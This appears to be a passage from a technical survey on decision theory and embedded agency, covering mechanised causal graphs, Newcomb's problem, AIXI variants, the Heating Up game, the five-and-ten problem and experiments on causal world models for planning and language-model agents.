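A reader of the summary objected that no clear boundary separates ordinary variables from mechanisms. People who reflect on what they do can change their policy because of a single event, but the method assumes mechanisms stay fixed within a round. Modeling a farmer who tastes the water and immediately gives up pumping would require an arrow from an ordinary variable to his decision rule, which Kenton and colleagues' definition doesn't allow. The objection seems right, although splitting the season into shorter rounds would deal with many such cases.

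### Which node does the agent set?

In a mechanised graph, an agent can set either its action or its decision rule. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses this choice to distinguish between the main decision theories.

In Newcomb's problem, they replace the player's "disposition" with her decision rule and let the predictor's rule P̃ depend on it:

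D̃ → D → U, D̃ → P̃ → P → U

A player can use this graph in three ways:

- **Condition on D.** Taking one box is evidence about her rule, which is evidence about the prediction and so about the money. She takes one box, as evidential decision theory recommends.
- **Set D.** The do-operator removes the arrow D̃ → D, so her action carries no information about the prediction. She takes both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends.
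- **Set D̃.** Changing her rule changes both her action and the prediction. She takes one box, as functional decision theory recommends. Its slogan is to choose how every instance of one's decision procedure should behave.

What the player does with her observations matters too. In a variant of the problem both boxes are transparent, and the predictor adds the million if it expects her to take one box on seeing it there. Evidential and causal theorists both condition on what she sees. The million is either there or not, so they tell her to take the extra $1,000. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, a player who does this can expect

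0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

A player whose rule is to take one box if it is full, and both if it isn't, can expect

0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

MacDermott and colleagues call a theory "updateless" if an agent following it picks a decision rule without conditioning on its observations. The player must follow an updateless theory to get the higher figure.

MacDermott and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "setting" a rule, using a game in which the player's opponent is a program with the same source code. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If setting the player's rule, D̃, means altering the compiled program in one machine, the opponent's program doesn't change. If it means altering what the source code compiles to everywhere, the opponent's rule changes too, and the graph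 needs an arrow to it from D̃. They call this second kind of causation logical rather than physical.

Combining these choices gives six theories.

| Theory | What the agent does | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Identical opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | conditions on D and observations | one box | both | cooperate |
| Causal | sets D, conditions on observations | both | both | defect |
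| Updateful functional | sets D logically, conditions on observations | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | conditions on D̃ | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | sets D̃ physically | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | sets D̃ logically | one box | one box | cooperate |

The graph shows what an agent would need to know to follow each theory, though not which theory is right. For evidential theory, records of similar agents are enough. For causal theory, the agent could use data from an experiment that assigns actions to similar agents at random, provided the predictor couldn't foresee the assignments. Functional theory requires knowing the effects of a logical intervention, and MacDermott and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to learn these, even in principle. They think updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute.

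### Placing the decision inside the agent

The physical reading of D̃ treats an agent's rule as part of a machine. An agent could go further and place its decision at the state of the circuits that produce its choice rather than at the output.

Suppose an automatic controller takes over the filtered pump. Its circuits, C, send a signal D to the pump. To keep the example short, let the circuits draw so much current when they settle on "pump" that they dim a frost heater on the same supply. This costs 2 units of yield:

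C → D → pump → yield, and C → heater → yield

| Where the controller places its decision | Predicted change in yield from pumping |
|---|---|
| At the signal, do(D = pump) | +1 |
| At the circuits, do(C = pump) | +1 − 2 = −1 |

Applying do(D = pump) removes the arrow from C to D and leaves the circuits unchanged. This correctly describes a visitor pressing the pump's switch, but the controller can send the signal only through its circuits. Schwarz's player had a similar problem when she learned what would happen if a muscle twitch made her take one box.

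Moving the decision from D to C also changes how the controller should interpret the correlation in its records between the signal and the dimmed heater. When the decision is at D, the circuits are a common cause of both, so a careful analyst would treat them as a confounder and discard the correlation. If the decision is at C, the correlation is an effect of the controller's choice, so the controller should take it into account.

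Placing the decision at C requires the controller to have a model of its own hardware. It can also make the intervention ambiguous. Many states of the circuits may lead to the same signal while drawing different amounts of current, so do(C = pump) can leave the current unspecified, just as "raise total cholesterol" doesn't specify which kind of cholesterol to raise. The circuits also have causes of their own, so the modeler has to choose how far back to place the decision. In Newcomb's problem, if a player places her decision at a brain state that the predictor has already examined, the prediction becomes an effect of her decision. Causal decision theorists would reply that she can no longer change that state.

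### An action as a change to the whole state

All these graphs require someone to divide the world into variables before saying what an action does to them. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, starts from the action instead. The state includes everything about the environment, and the agent's own memory too. An action is a function that turns each possible state into another state. A process then runs and produces an outcome:

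outcome of action a = process(do(a)(state))

In a small version of the farm, the state is the pair (moisture, salt), and the growing season turns it into a yield of 2 × moisture − salt. Without the filter, the pump turns (m, s) into (m + 1, s + 3). Suppose the farmer can also scrape salt off the soil, which turns (m, s) into (m, 0). If he starts from (0, 0), the order of the two actions matters:

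Pump, then scrape: (0, 0) → (1, 3) → (1, 0), so the yield is 2

Scrape, then pump: (0, 0) → (0, 0) → (1, 3), so the yield is −1

An ordinary do-expression does not specify the order of interventions. Cohen shows that every ordinary causal model can be rewritten as a special case of his framework. In these rewritten models, interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and a later intervention on the same variable overwrites an earlier one.

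In this framework, an action doesn't automatically count as an intervention. For Cohen, a mechanism is a rule that predicts one variable from others and stays correct after many further actions. An action is a "surgical" intervention if it replaces exactly one mechanism with another that also stays correct after further actions. Watering from the rainwater tank qualifies because it changes only the mechanism for moisture, while using the pump doesn't because it also changes the mechanism for salt.

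Cohen's main example is a robot that arranges dominoes, chooses one to push and waits for the rest to fall. Removing one domino can be a surgical intervention, because each remaining domino still knocks over the next if they stand close enough. But pushing the chain from the other end reverses the causal graph's arrows, so no single graph covers everything the robot can do.

The framework also gives an exact test of a simplified model. Acting in the world and then measuring must give the same result as measuring first and then acting in the model. The model's prediction from the measured state must also match what happens when the real process runs. The farmer's original model, which recorded only moisture, passes this test for every state in his records from before he bought the pump, when there was no added salt. After he pumps, the model still gives the right moisture but predicts the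 wrong yield.

Defining actions on the complete state removes the ambiguity about cholesterol, because two drugs that change the body differently are different functions. Cohen accepts that this is impractical for most scientific uses. Nobody can write down the full state of a patient, so an agent has to work with a simplified model.

### Routes that nobody has thought of

A more expressive graph doesn't help an agent that has no idea a route exists. The farmer could draw the path through the salt only once he at least suspected that the water was salty. Cohen's functions avoid this problem only if they describe the real state in full. If the farmer's version of the state records only moisture, his function for the pump can't represent the salt.

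Algorithms that learn arrows from experiments have a related limitation. Kenton and colleagues' method finds arrows only between variables that somebody has listed, and it requires a way to measure and set each one. It can identify the mouse's decision only if the list includes the cheese or a variable between the decision and the cheese.

A missing arrow can also give false reassurance. If the farmer leaves the neighbour's well out of his diagram, he will find no incentive to affect it and no impact on it. Carey's theorem is still correct, because it rules out an incentive only when the diagram shows the correct paths.

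An agent can include an influence in its graph without knowing the mechanism behind it. The farmer could draw a direct arrow of unknown strength from the pump to the yield, to represent any effect the pump might have on yield besides adding water. But he would first have to suspect that the pump did something else. The arrow also covers only yield, so he would need another for every other outcome he cared about, including any he had not thought to put in the graph.

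## What if the process of deciding has effects of its own?

The pump controller's circuits dimmed the frost heater only when they settled on "pump", so the harm depended on the decision. Deliberation can also do harm before it produces a decision. A computer gives off heat, draws current and takes time while it deliberates, whatever answer it reaches. If any of these affects the outcome, an agent that compares only the effects of its possible actions may misjudge all of those actions.

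### The Heating Up game

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes a game in which the process of deciding has effects of its own. An agent faces a box that holds ten prizes, each worth 1, and normally lets each agent take one. The agent can take all ten if it cracks the box, but to learn how, it must reverse a hash. A hash is a calculation that is easy to do and extremely hard to undo, so the agent has to work through an enormous number of possibilities. The box also has a thermometer. If the thermometer detects too much heat coming from the agent, the box destroys all the prizes, and the agent gets 0 whatever it does next.

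An agent that plans in the usual way has a graph with one arrow, from its action to its reward. The game needs two more variables:

deliberation → action → reward, and deliberation → heat → reward

The route through heat is a side channel that starts from the process of choosing. Suppose that searching at full speed always overheats the agent and searching at a tenth of that speed never does.

| What the agent does | Reward it expects | Reward it gets |
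|---|---|---|
| Takes one prize without searching | 1 | 1 |
| Searches at full speed, then cracks the box | 10 | 0 |
| Searches at full speed, then settles for one prize | 1 | 0 |
| Searches slowly, then cracks the box | 10 | 10 |

The agent expects 10 from do(action = crack) because the do-operator removes the arrow from deliberation to action, which leaves the search out of the calculation. That forecast would be right for an agent that found the answer written on the lid. No forecast that depends only on the action can be right in every row, since cracking the box yields 0 in one row and 10 in another.

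The agent has to decide whether to search before it starts, because if it notices the heat only at the end, the prizes are already gone. If a search has probability h of overheating the agent and otherwise succeeds, searching is worth 10 × (1 − h), which is more than 1 as long as h is below 0.9. This decision also takes some computing, but only a line of arithmetic once the agent knows h. Estimating h may be harder. An agent that simulated its own processor in detail to predict whether the search would overheat it might overheat during the simulation.

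### AIXI and its two channels

Soares uses the game to show what is missing from the framework behind AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. In this framework, the agent and its environment interact only through two channels. Each turn, the agent sends an action through one, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward through the other. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison of the agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him.

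For environments without randomness, AIXI works like this:

1. List every computer program that could be the environment, and give a program that is n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A 10-bit program therefore starts with about 1,000 times the weight of a 20-bit one.
2. Discard the programs that would have produced different observations or rewards from the ones so far.
3. For every possible sequence of actions up to some horizon, run the remaining programs and average the total reward, using the weights.
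4. Take the first action of the best sequence, see what happens and go back to step 2.

No computer can do all this, because the list is infinite and some of the programs never finish. AIXI is a theoretical standard for comparing real systems, and researchers have built rough approximations to it.

In step 3, each program receives only a list of actions, so it has no input for how much computation AIXI used to choose them. The same gap exists in a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which scores an agent by its weighted average reward over all these environments.

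No environment on the list can represent the Heating Up game, as a pair of agents shows. One agent finds the way into the box by a long search, and the other has the answer stored in memory, but both give the same output after every possible series of observations. In the framework, an agent is a function from observations to actions, so these two count as the same agent and every environment on the list rewards them equally. In the Heating Up game, the first gets 0 and the second gets 10.

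Scaling AIXI down to something a computer could run creates another difficulty. Suppose the agent considers only environments that need at most t steps of computing per turn. Checking all of them takes the agent more than t steps per turn. The real environment contains the agent's computer, so it also needs more than t steps, and the agent doesn't consider it. As Soares points out, such an agent assigns zero probability to its own existence.

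### What a heat sensor would change

The gap that Soares identifies may seem easy to close with a sensor. If the agent could observe readings from a thermometer on its processor, it could learn from experience which actions go with which temperatures, and plan accordingly.

He replies that an agent with a high score on Legg and Hutter's measure might do well if somebody gave it a heat channel, but that the score is no reason to expect this. The score comes from environments in which computing has no effects, and the Heating Up game violates that assumption. He also thinks that a time-limited version of AIXI would almost certainly fail, because it can't consider computing less for a few turns.

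The point about computing less seems decisive for AIXI. With a sensor, the agent can predict the heat from its computation but still can't reduce it. A designer could add an action that slows the processor, which would make heat an ordinary effect of an action. But the designer would first have to know that heat matters, and the evolved circuits that depended on a soldering iron or an oscilloscope suggest there might be many other side channels.

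### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Another approach is to make the agent part of what it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct version, an agent they call joint AIXI. Each of its hypotheses is a program that generates the whole history, including the agent's own actions, and so models both the agent and the environment.

When joint AIXI considers an action, it first updates the weights as if it had observed itself taking that action:

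new weight = old weight × (probability this program gives to the action) / (weighted average of that probability over all programs)

Joint AIXI then uses the new weights to predict the reward. Schwarz's agent did the same when its decision to act raised its probability, from 0.5 to 0.82, for an outcome it couldn't affect. Joint AIXI is therefore a kind of evidential decision theorist, and its actions change its beliefs about the environment even if they don't affect the environment.

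In the worst case, it learns less well than AIXI, although it explains more of its history. This can happen even in an environment that just copies the agent, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 each turn and its reward is the number it chose.

AIXI has no trouble predicting the rewards here. Suppose that the copying program, which is never wrong, starts with a weight of one in a thousand. AIXI then always gives the true series of rewards a probability of at least one in a thousand, however long the series gets. Each time AIXI gives the right reward a probability of one half or less, the probability of the series falls by at least half. That can happen at most nine times, because ten halvings would take the probability below one in a thousand.

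Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier result about sequence prediction to prove that, for some sequences of actions, its forecasts never settle on the right reward, and the probability it gives to the true series of rewards falls towards zero. This happens because a program can gain weight by predicting the actions well, even if it is useless for predicting rewards.

Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities that joint AIXI gives to the next symbol can add up to less than 1. The repair is to normalise them by dividing each one by their sum. If the right reward has a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.01, then 0.39 is missing, and normalisation raises the right reward's probability to 0.6 / 0.61, or about 0.98.

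Wyeth and Hutter prove that after normalisation the forecasts approach certainty in any deterministic environment that a program can compute, whatever the agent does, provided the environment never stops responding. In the copying environment, the wrong reward must therefore have been getting a negligible share of the probability, with the rest on the history ending. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

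The failure also requires an adversary to choose a sequence of actions that no program could compute. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI's own choices are not computable either, so those choices lie outside its hypotheses and the usual guarantees don't apply. But joint AIXI might never choose a harmful sequence. The best policy in the copying environment is to choose 1 every time, and joint AIXI can learn the resulting history because it is simple. Whether joint AIXI behaves well when it chooses its own actions is an open question.

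Wyeth and Hutter also mention a compromise in which hypotheses still generate actions, but their weights depend only on how well they predict observations and rewards given those actions. This compromise gives any series of rewards at least a fixed fraction of the probability AIXI does, so it keeps a guarantee like AIXI's in the copying environment.

### Hypotheses that contain the agent

Joint AIXI tries to predict itself, but none of its hypotheses describes Joint AIXI. AIXI has a similar problem when it interacts with another AIXI, because none of the programs it considers can compute the other player's behaviour.

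An agent's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give the true hypothesis some positive probability. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why this is hard to achieve for two agents that model each other. Suppose agent 1's policy isn't among agent 2's hypotheses. Adding it changes agent 2's beliefs, and so may change agent 2's best policy to one that isn't among agent 1's hypotheses. Adding that policy may then change agent 1's best policy, and so on. The solution has to be a set of hypotheses that already contains the best policies of agents that use it.

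In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano provided a tool for this called a reflective oracle. An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", where the program may consult the same oracle.

Letting a program ask about its own output seems to lead to contradiction. Suppose a program asks an oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the probability is 0, and if it always answers no, the probability is 1, so both answers are false. A reflective oracle avoids this because it may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the question, which here is one half. If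 it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so a random answer is allowed.

With such an oracle, theorists can define a "reflective AIXI" whose hypotheses include environments that contain other reflective AIXIs. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually converge on the oracle's answers, though there may never be a way to tell how close they are. Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI as an excellent and perhaps underrated approach, and point out that AIXI has no comparable result. Its main limitation, which they consider serious, is that it is still a theory of agents with unlimited computing power.

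Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its own behaviour as well as its environment's. AIXI plans a whole sequence of actions, while Self-AIXI considers only its next action and assumes that afterwards it will behave as it predicts. A small example shows how much can depend on that prediction. Suppose that sowing costs 1 now and harvesting brings 5 later. AIXI plans to do both and expects 4. If Self-AIXI thinks there is only a 10% chance that it will bother to harvest, it values sowing at

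0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5

and doesn't sow. It will sow only if it puts the chance above 20%. It can learn to trust itself if its record shows that it usually takes the better option when one comes up.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's under certain assumptions. One is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers possible, but they didn't prove that any particular set of policies meets this condition. According to Meulemans and colleagues, later work showed that reflective oracles can provide such a set. Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about the environment.

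### Embedded Bayesian agents

Meulemans and colleagues combine joint AIXI's single set of beliefs with hypotheses that contain the agent. Each hypothesis, which they call a universe, gives a probability to every action and observation after any history. An "embedded Bayesian agent" updates its beliefs about universes after each action and each observation. Its best response is the policy with the highest expected reward when it treats its own actions as evidence.

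If the agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, its forecasts of its own actions and its observations provably converge to the true probabilities. The true universe includes the agent's policy, which depends on the agent's starting beliefs, so changing those beliefs also changes the universe they have to contain. The best response also requires a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent gives every possible history some probability. Otherwise it couldn't calculate what to expect after an action it was certain not to take.

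Another theorem covers games that the same players repeat forever, seeing each other's actions and knowing their own payoffs. If every player's beliefs satisfy both conditions, play eventually gets arbitrarily close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each player responds optimally to its own beliefs and those beliefs correctly predict what happens.

Such an equilibrium can be cooperative where standard game theory predicts conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, which the two programs with the same source code were playing, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

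Meulemans and colleagues analyse two players who are copies but don't know it, and who care only about the current round. Each starts out thinking that the other may be a copy, or may have a policy drawn independently from a large pool. Cooperating gains 1 if they are copies and loses 1 if they aren't, so each player cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

Let the starting belief be 0.3, and suppose that half the policies in the pool would defect in the first round and 30% would defect in the first two. A copy is certain to make matching choices, while an independent player matches only by chance. After one round of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

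0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Share of the pool that would defect this long | Probability of a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.30 | defect |
| 1 | 50% | 0.46 | defect |
| 2 | 30% | 0.59 | cooperate |

Both players cooperate from the third round on. But if 20% of the pool would defect forever, players who start with a belief of one in six or less never cooperate. Both outcomes are consistent with the theorem, so the result depends on the starting beliefs.

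Meulemans and colleagues argue that a high starting belief in copies is reasonable, because a universe with two copies of one policy is simpler to describe than a universe with two unrelated policies. If one policy takes 20 bits to write down, two copies need little more than 20 bits, while two unrelated policies need about 40. They also prove that if an agent's starting beliefs about itself and its environment are independent, it behaves exactly like one that stands outside its environment, so everything distinctive about these agents comes from the connection between the two sets of beliefs.

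To satisfy the grain of truth, the paper adapts reflective oracles and also introduces an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. This oracle answers questions about the forecasts of a mixture of all the universes under consideration, including those whose inhabitants consult the oracle. However, all agents that use it must share the same starting beliefs, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. With either device, every agent must consult the same oracle, which the authors describe as a kind of precomputed consistency. Any version that a computer could run would probably lack the grain of truth, and the authors don't know how much of the benefit would remain.

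### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that knows itself well can run into trouble even if its computation has no physical effects. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant give the five-and-ten problem as an example in their survey *Embedded Agency* (2019). An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it keeps whichever it takes. It knows its own program and the rules of the game.

The agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y," where x is greater than y. If it finds one in the time allowed, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. The rule looks safe because the $10 is worth more.

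Let S be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof the agent can find.
2. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half has a false condition and is true as well.
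5. So if S is provable, S is true.

The agent knows its own program, so it can go through this argument itself. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a proof system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. So a proof of S exists, and with enough time the agent finds it and takes the $5.

The proof is correct, and S is true because the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent's error is to treat S as a prediction of what would happen if it did. It needed the effect of do(take the $10), which is that it gets $10.

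The do-operator solves this game, but someone first has to specify which variable is the agent's action. When the agent is part of a larger program, nothing specifies this variable. Soares asked how to locate an agent in an environment that contains it, and what it means to ask what "would happen" if a deterministic program gave an output that it doesn't give. He regarded both questions as unsolved.

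Meulemans and colleagues offer uncertainty as a substitute for an answer. An embedded Bayesian agent is never sure which policy it is running, so it can always ask what to expect if it turns out to be an agent that takes the $10. This avoids the false condition that made S true, but the answer can still be badly wrong. Suppose that an agent believes in three possible universes:

| Universe | Starting probability | Agent's behaviour | Value of the $10 note |
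|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 0.9 | always takes the $5 | not specified |
| Forgery | 0.099 | picks at random | $0 |
| Genuine | 0.001 | picks at random | $10 |

Taking the $10 would rule out the first universe and leave the other two at odds of 99 to 1. The agent therefore expects 0.01 × $10, or 10 cents, from taking the $10, so it takes the $5. Each time, its belief in the first universe grows, and the odds between the other two stay the same. Its forecasts soon become almost perfect, as the convergence theorem guarantees, because it takes the $5 and gets $5 every time.

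A patient agent might try the $10 once to find out. The trial costs $4.90 on average and has a 1% chance of revealing an extra $5 a day, so it pays only if the agent expects to play for about 100 more days. With a low enough starting probability, the trial would not pay even then. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that, for their agents in any environment, any deterministic policy, however bad, is the best response under some starting beliefs.

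The Aitions, who never skipped their ritual, were stuck in a similar way. An agent that treats its own actions as evidence can also get stuck by believing that merely breaking its habit would show that it lives in a bad universe.

### Which of these agents could play the Heating Up game?

An agent that conditions on its actions can notice some effects of deliberation that the do-operator hides. Suppose the agent has records of 100 similar agents playing the Heating Up game. Fifty took one prize without searching and got 1. The other fifty searched, tried to crack the box and got 0. The agent's conditional forecast for cracking the box is then 0, because agents that try to crack it have usually overheated. A causal model that leaves out heat still forecasts 10 for do(action = crack).

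Meulemans and colleagues argue that the do-operator is artificial for an agent whose decisions unfold inside the system it models, because no outside force makes the change. The game gives their argument some support. But the conditional forecast for taking one prize is 1, which is wrong if the agent has already overheated while computing its forecasts. To correct the forecast, the agent would need a variable for how much it has computed, and a history of actions and observations doesn't contain one unless a sensor records it.

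Predicting the heat would not be enough either. Embedded Bayesian agents can consider universes in which a busy processor destroys the prizes, and they would learn to predict this if their prior had a grain of truth, meaning that it gave the true universe some probability. But they would still run their full planning procedure every turn, because that procedure defines them and skipping it is not one of their options. So an agent could play every day, correctly forecast that it would overheat and get nothing, and be unable to act on the forecast.

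The reflective universal inductor limits how often a program may consult the oracle before each output. The limit is there so that the oracle can be proved to exist. It doesn't represent a budget for thinking, because consulting the oracle uses no physical resources. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how an agent could safely modify its own decision procedure, which is roughly what choosing to think less would involve.

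Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest towards including physical effects in their 2012 work on "space-time embedded intelligence". In their most extreme model, the universe is a single machine with a memory tape, and the agent is only some of the bits on that tape. The agent's computation is then part of the universe's computation, so it can have any effect the machine's rules allow, including heat.

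| Proposal | What each hypothesis describes | Are the agent's actions evidence about its environment? | Does it cover physical effects of computing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | the environment | no | no |
| Reflective AIXI | the environment, which may contain similar agents | no | no |
| Self-AIXI | the environment and the agent, separately | no | no |
| Joint AIXI | the environment and the agent together | yes | no |
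| Embedded Bayesian agents | both together, with similar agents allowed | yes | no |
| Space-time embedding | one machine that computes everything | depends on the beliefs supplied | yes |

Orseau and Ring's model can express the Heating Up game but is little help in playing it. Soares objects that someone must supply the beliefs about the environment in advance, which was the hard part of the problem. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture every problem of being embedded, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

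## How can an agent choose well when its model of its own effects is incomplete?

An agent always has to choose with an incomplete model of its own effects. It can measure what its actions do without finding out how, learn more of the causal structure, or allow for effects it doesn't know about. A designer can also deliberately make the agent ignore some of its effects. Each approach fails in different circumstances.

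### Measuring total effects

From his random trials, the farmer could tell that he should leave the pump off, even without knowing about the salt.

Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, gives a more general condition for learning effects from experience. Suppose an agent observes the full state s of a system, and nothing unobserved affects both its action a and the outcome y. Then

P(y | s, a) = P(y | s, do(a))

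The agent can learn the effects of its actions without a causal graph if it has enough records of what it did and what followed. Side channels do no harm here, because the recorded outcomes already include their effects.

If something unobserved does affect both the action and the outcome, more records don't help. Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, consider agents that coordinate several services, such as payment and shipping. In an invented example, shop staff take payment only when an item is in stock, and every such order ships. An agent that can't see the stock learns from the records that payment always leads to shipment. If it then takes payment for every order when 60% of items are in stock, only 60% of orders ship. Song and Cai prove that the average squared error of such a forecast is at least the square of the gap between the forecast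 and the true average, which here is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The agent can close the gap by running its own trials, as long as no unrecorded factor influences which orders it tries.

Trials are much less useful for actions that nobody has tried. Suppose the farmer has tested pumping and has tested scraping salt off the soil, but has never tested them together.

| Action | Change in yield |
|---|---|
| Pump one unit | −1 |
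| Scrape a field that has no added salt | 0 |
| Pump, then scrape (sum of the two results above) | −1 |
| Pump, then scrape (what happens) | +2 |

Adding the two measured effects gives the wrong answer because scraping only matters once there is salt to remove. A farmer with a correct model of moisture and salt could predict the +2 without trying both actions together.

### Testing causal models on untried actions

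Madapathi tested whether causal structure gives this advantage in practice in seven simulated systems, five with 10 variables and two with 20. Each model learned from 10,000 steps, and at about half of them the program set a randomly chosen variable to a random value. One model had a separate mechanism for each variable and learned which variables affected which. Three general-purpose neural networks treated the action as just another input.

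A planner then used each model to simulate six possible actions three steps ahead. It rejected any action it predicted would push a "safety" variable over a limit, and did nothing if no action remained. Some tests used actions that set two variables at once, which never happened in training. In the scores below, 0 matches a planner given the true mechanisms, and 1 matches a planner that assumes its actions change nothing.

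| Model (10-variable systems) | Excess safety violations, one variable set | Two variables set (untried) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model of the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Best general-purpose network, told which variables each action sets | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| The same network, not told | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Causal model of variables it invented itself | 0.68 | 0.73 |

For familiar actions, the gap between the top two rows could be chance, since the causal model was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs. For untried actions, it was safer in 13 of 15. On the larger systems, it scored 0.41 against 0.53 when the actions were familiar and 0.40 against 0.54 when they were untried, but these results come from only two graphs.

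The model in the last row failed because an instruction to set a given variable changed an internal quantity that didn't correspond to that variable. When the planner set the right variable for the model, its score for familiar actions fell from 0.68 to 0.34. So a causal model can be worse than none if its interventions don't match the agent's actions.

Madapathi had earlier claimed that a causal model cut safety violations 36-fold, but withdrew the claim after finding that the model had learned a graph with no arrows. The new tests are more careful but still favour the causal model, because the simulated mechanisms are of the kind it assumes and the planner has an exact list of the variables each action sets. No action had a side channel, so the tests don't show how the causal model would do with the farmer's pump.

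### Causal structure for language-model agents

Song and Cai's method, Causal Compose, learns which parts of a system affect which others. It runs repeated trials and draws an arrow if it detects a response in at least one. Suppose each trial carries out the action with probability q and detects a real response with probability r. If there are E true arrows and N independent trials for each, then

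chance of missing any arrow ≤ E × e^(−Nqr)

With 10 arrows, q = 0.5 and r = 0.4, 27 trials per arrow keep this chance below 5%. If nobody measures the variable that responds, r is zero and no number of trials is enough. The formula also doesn't account for false arrows, which a single coincidence could produce under this rule.

In simulations, strengthening a hidden common cause raised the error of a model trained on past sequences from 0.043 to 16.309, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed at about 0.040. The causal model's advantage was smaller when the agent's observable variables revealed more about the hidden cause.

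They also gave language-model agents different models of their surroundings and measured how often the agents completed household tasks in a text-based simulation and customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline.

| Model given to the agent | Household | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 38% | 18% |
| Patterns in past sequences | 37% | 33% | 33% |
| True causal structure | 43% | 52% | 24% |
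| Causal Compose | 50% | 55% | 39% |

Causal Compose did best, but knowing the causal structure can't be the whole reason, because agents with the true structure did worse on all three. Causal Compose can also check that an action's prerequisites are in place and compare each result with its prediction. In another test, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of agents with the true structure from 45% to 75% without changing the graph. None of the results in the table have confidence intervals, and Song and Cai advise treating such results as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings.

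### What an agent must know to cope with change

These experiments compare particular models, but Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a result about any agent that copes well with enough changes to its environment, whatever its design or training.

The agent receives a description of what has changed and then chooses a policy. Its regret is how far the policy's average utility falls short of the best possible. Each change is a "local" intervention, which alters a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as fixing it or adding 2 to it. Random mixtures of these changes also count.

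If the agent has zero regret after every such change, its policies contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that affect its utility. If its regret is at most δ, they still yield an approximate causal model. The errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak arrows may be missing. The proof assumes that:

- The agent's decision affects its utility directly, and not by changing anything in the environment.
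- Some changes to the environment alter the best policy.
- The variables include all common causes, although the agent needn't observe them.
- The probabilities are not finely tuned. For example, a variable might change only how widely results scatter and not their average, so that it never affects the best policy.

The barometer shows how the reconstruction works. A storm follows low pressure with probability 0.8. Suppose that an agent indoors takes an umbrella whenever the chance of a storm is above 0.4. Somebody tells it that they will force the pressure low with probability q and otherwise prevent any storm, so the chance of a storm is 0.8q. A perfect agent switches to taking the umbrella at q = 0.5. An observer who knows the 0.4 threshold and sees the agent switch can calculate

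P(storm | do(low pressure)) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

An agent that switched slightly late, at 0.52, would lead the observer to an estimate of 0.77.

Now suppose the person forces the barometer needle low instead of the pressure. The chance of a storm is 0.31q, which is never enough to justify an umbrella. An agent that mistook the needle for a cause would expect 0.72q and start taking an umbrella at about q = 0.56. To choose well in both cases, the agent has to respond differently to the two changes, and its responses reveal what it has learned about causes. In their proof, Richens and Everitt use the points where an agent switches decisions to recover the whole graph upstream of its utility.

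They also prove the converse, that a sufficiently accurate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. She can't experiment on them, so to make good decisions she must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The theorem doesn't show how an agent could acquire such a model. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data don't identify the causal model, the agent can't learn it and so can't cope with all the changes. A farmer who has only passive records has this problem.

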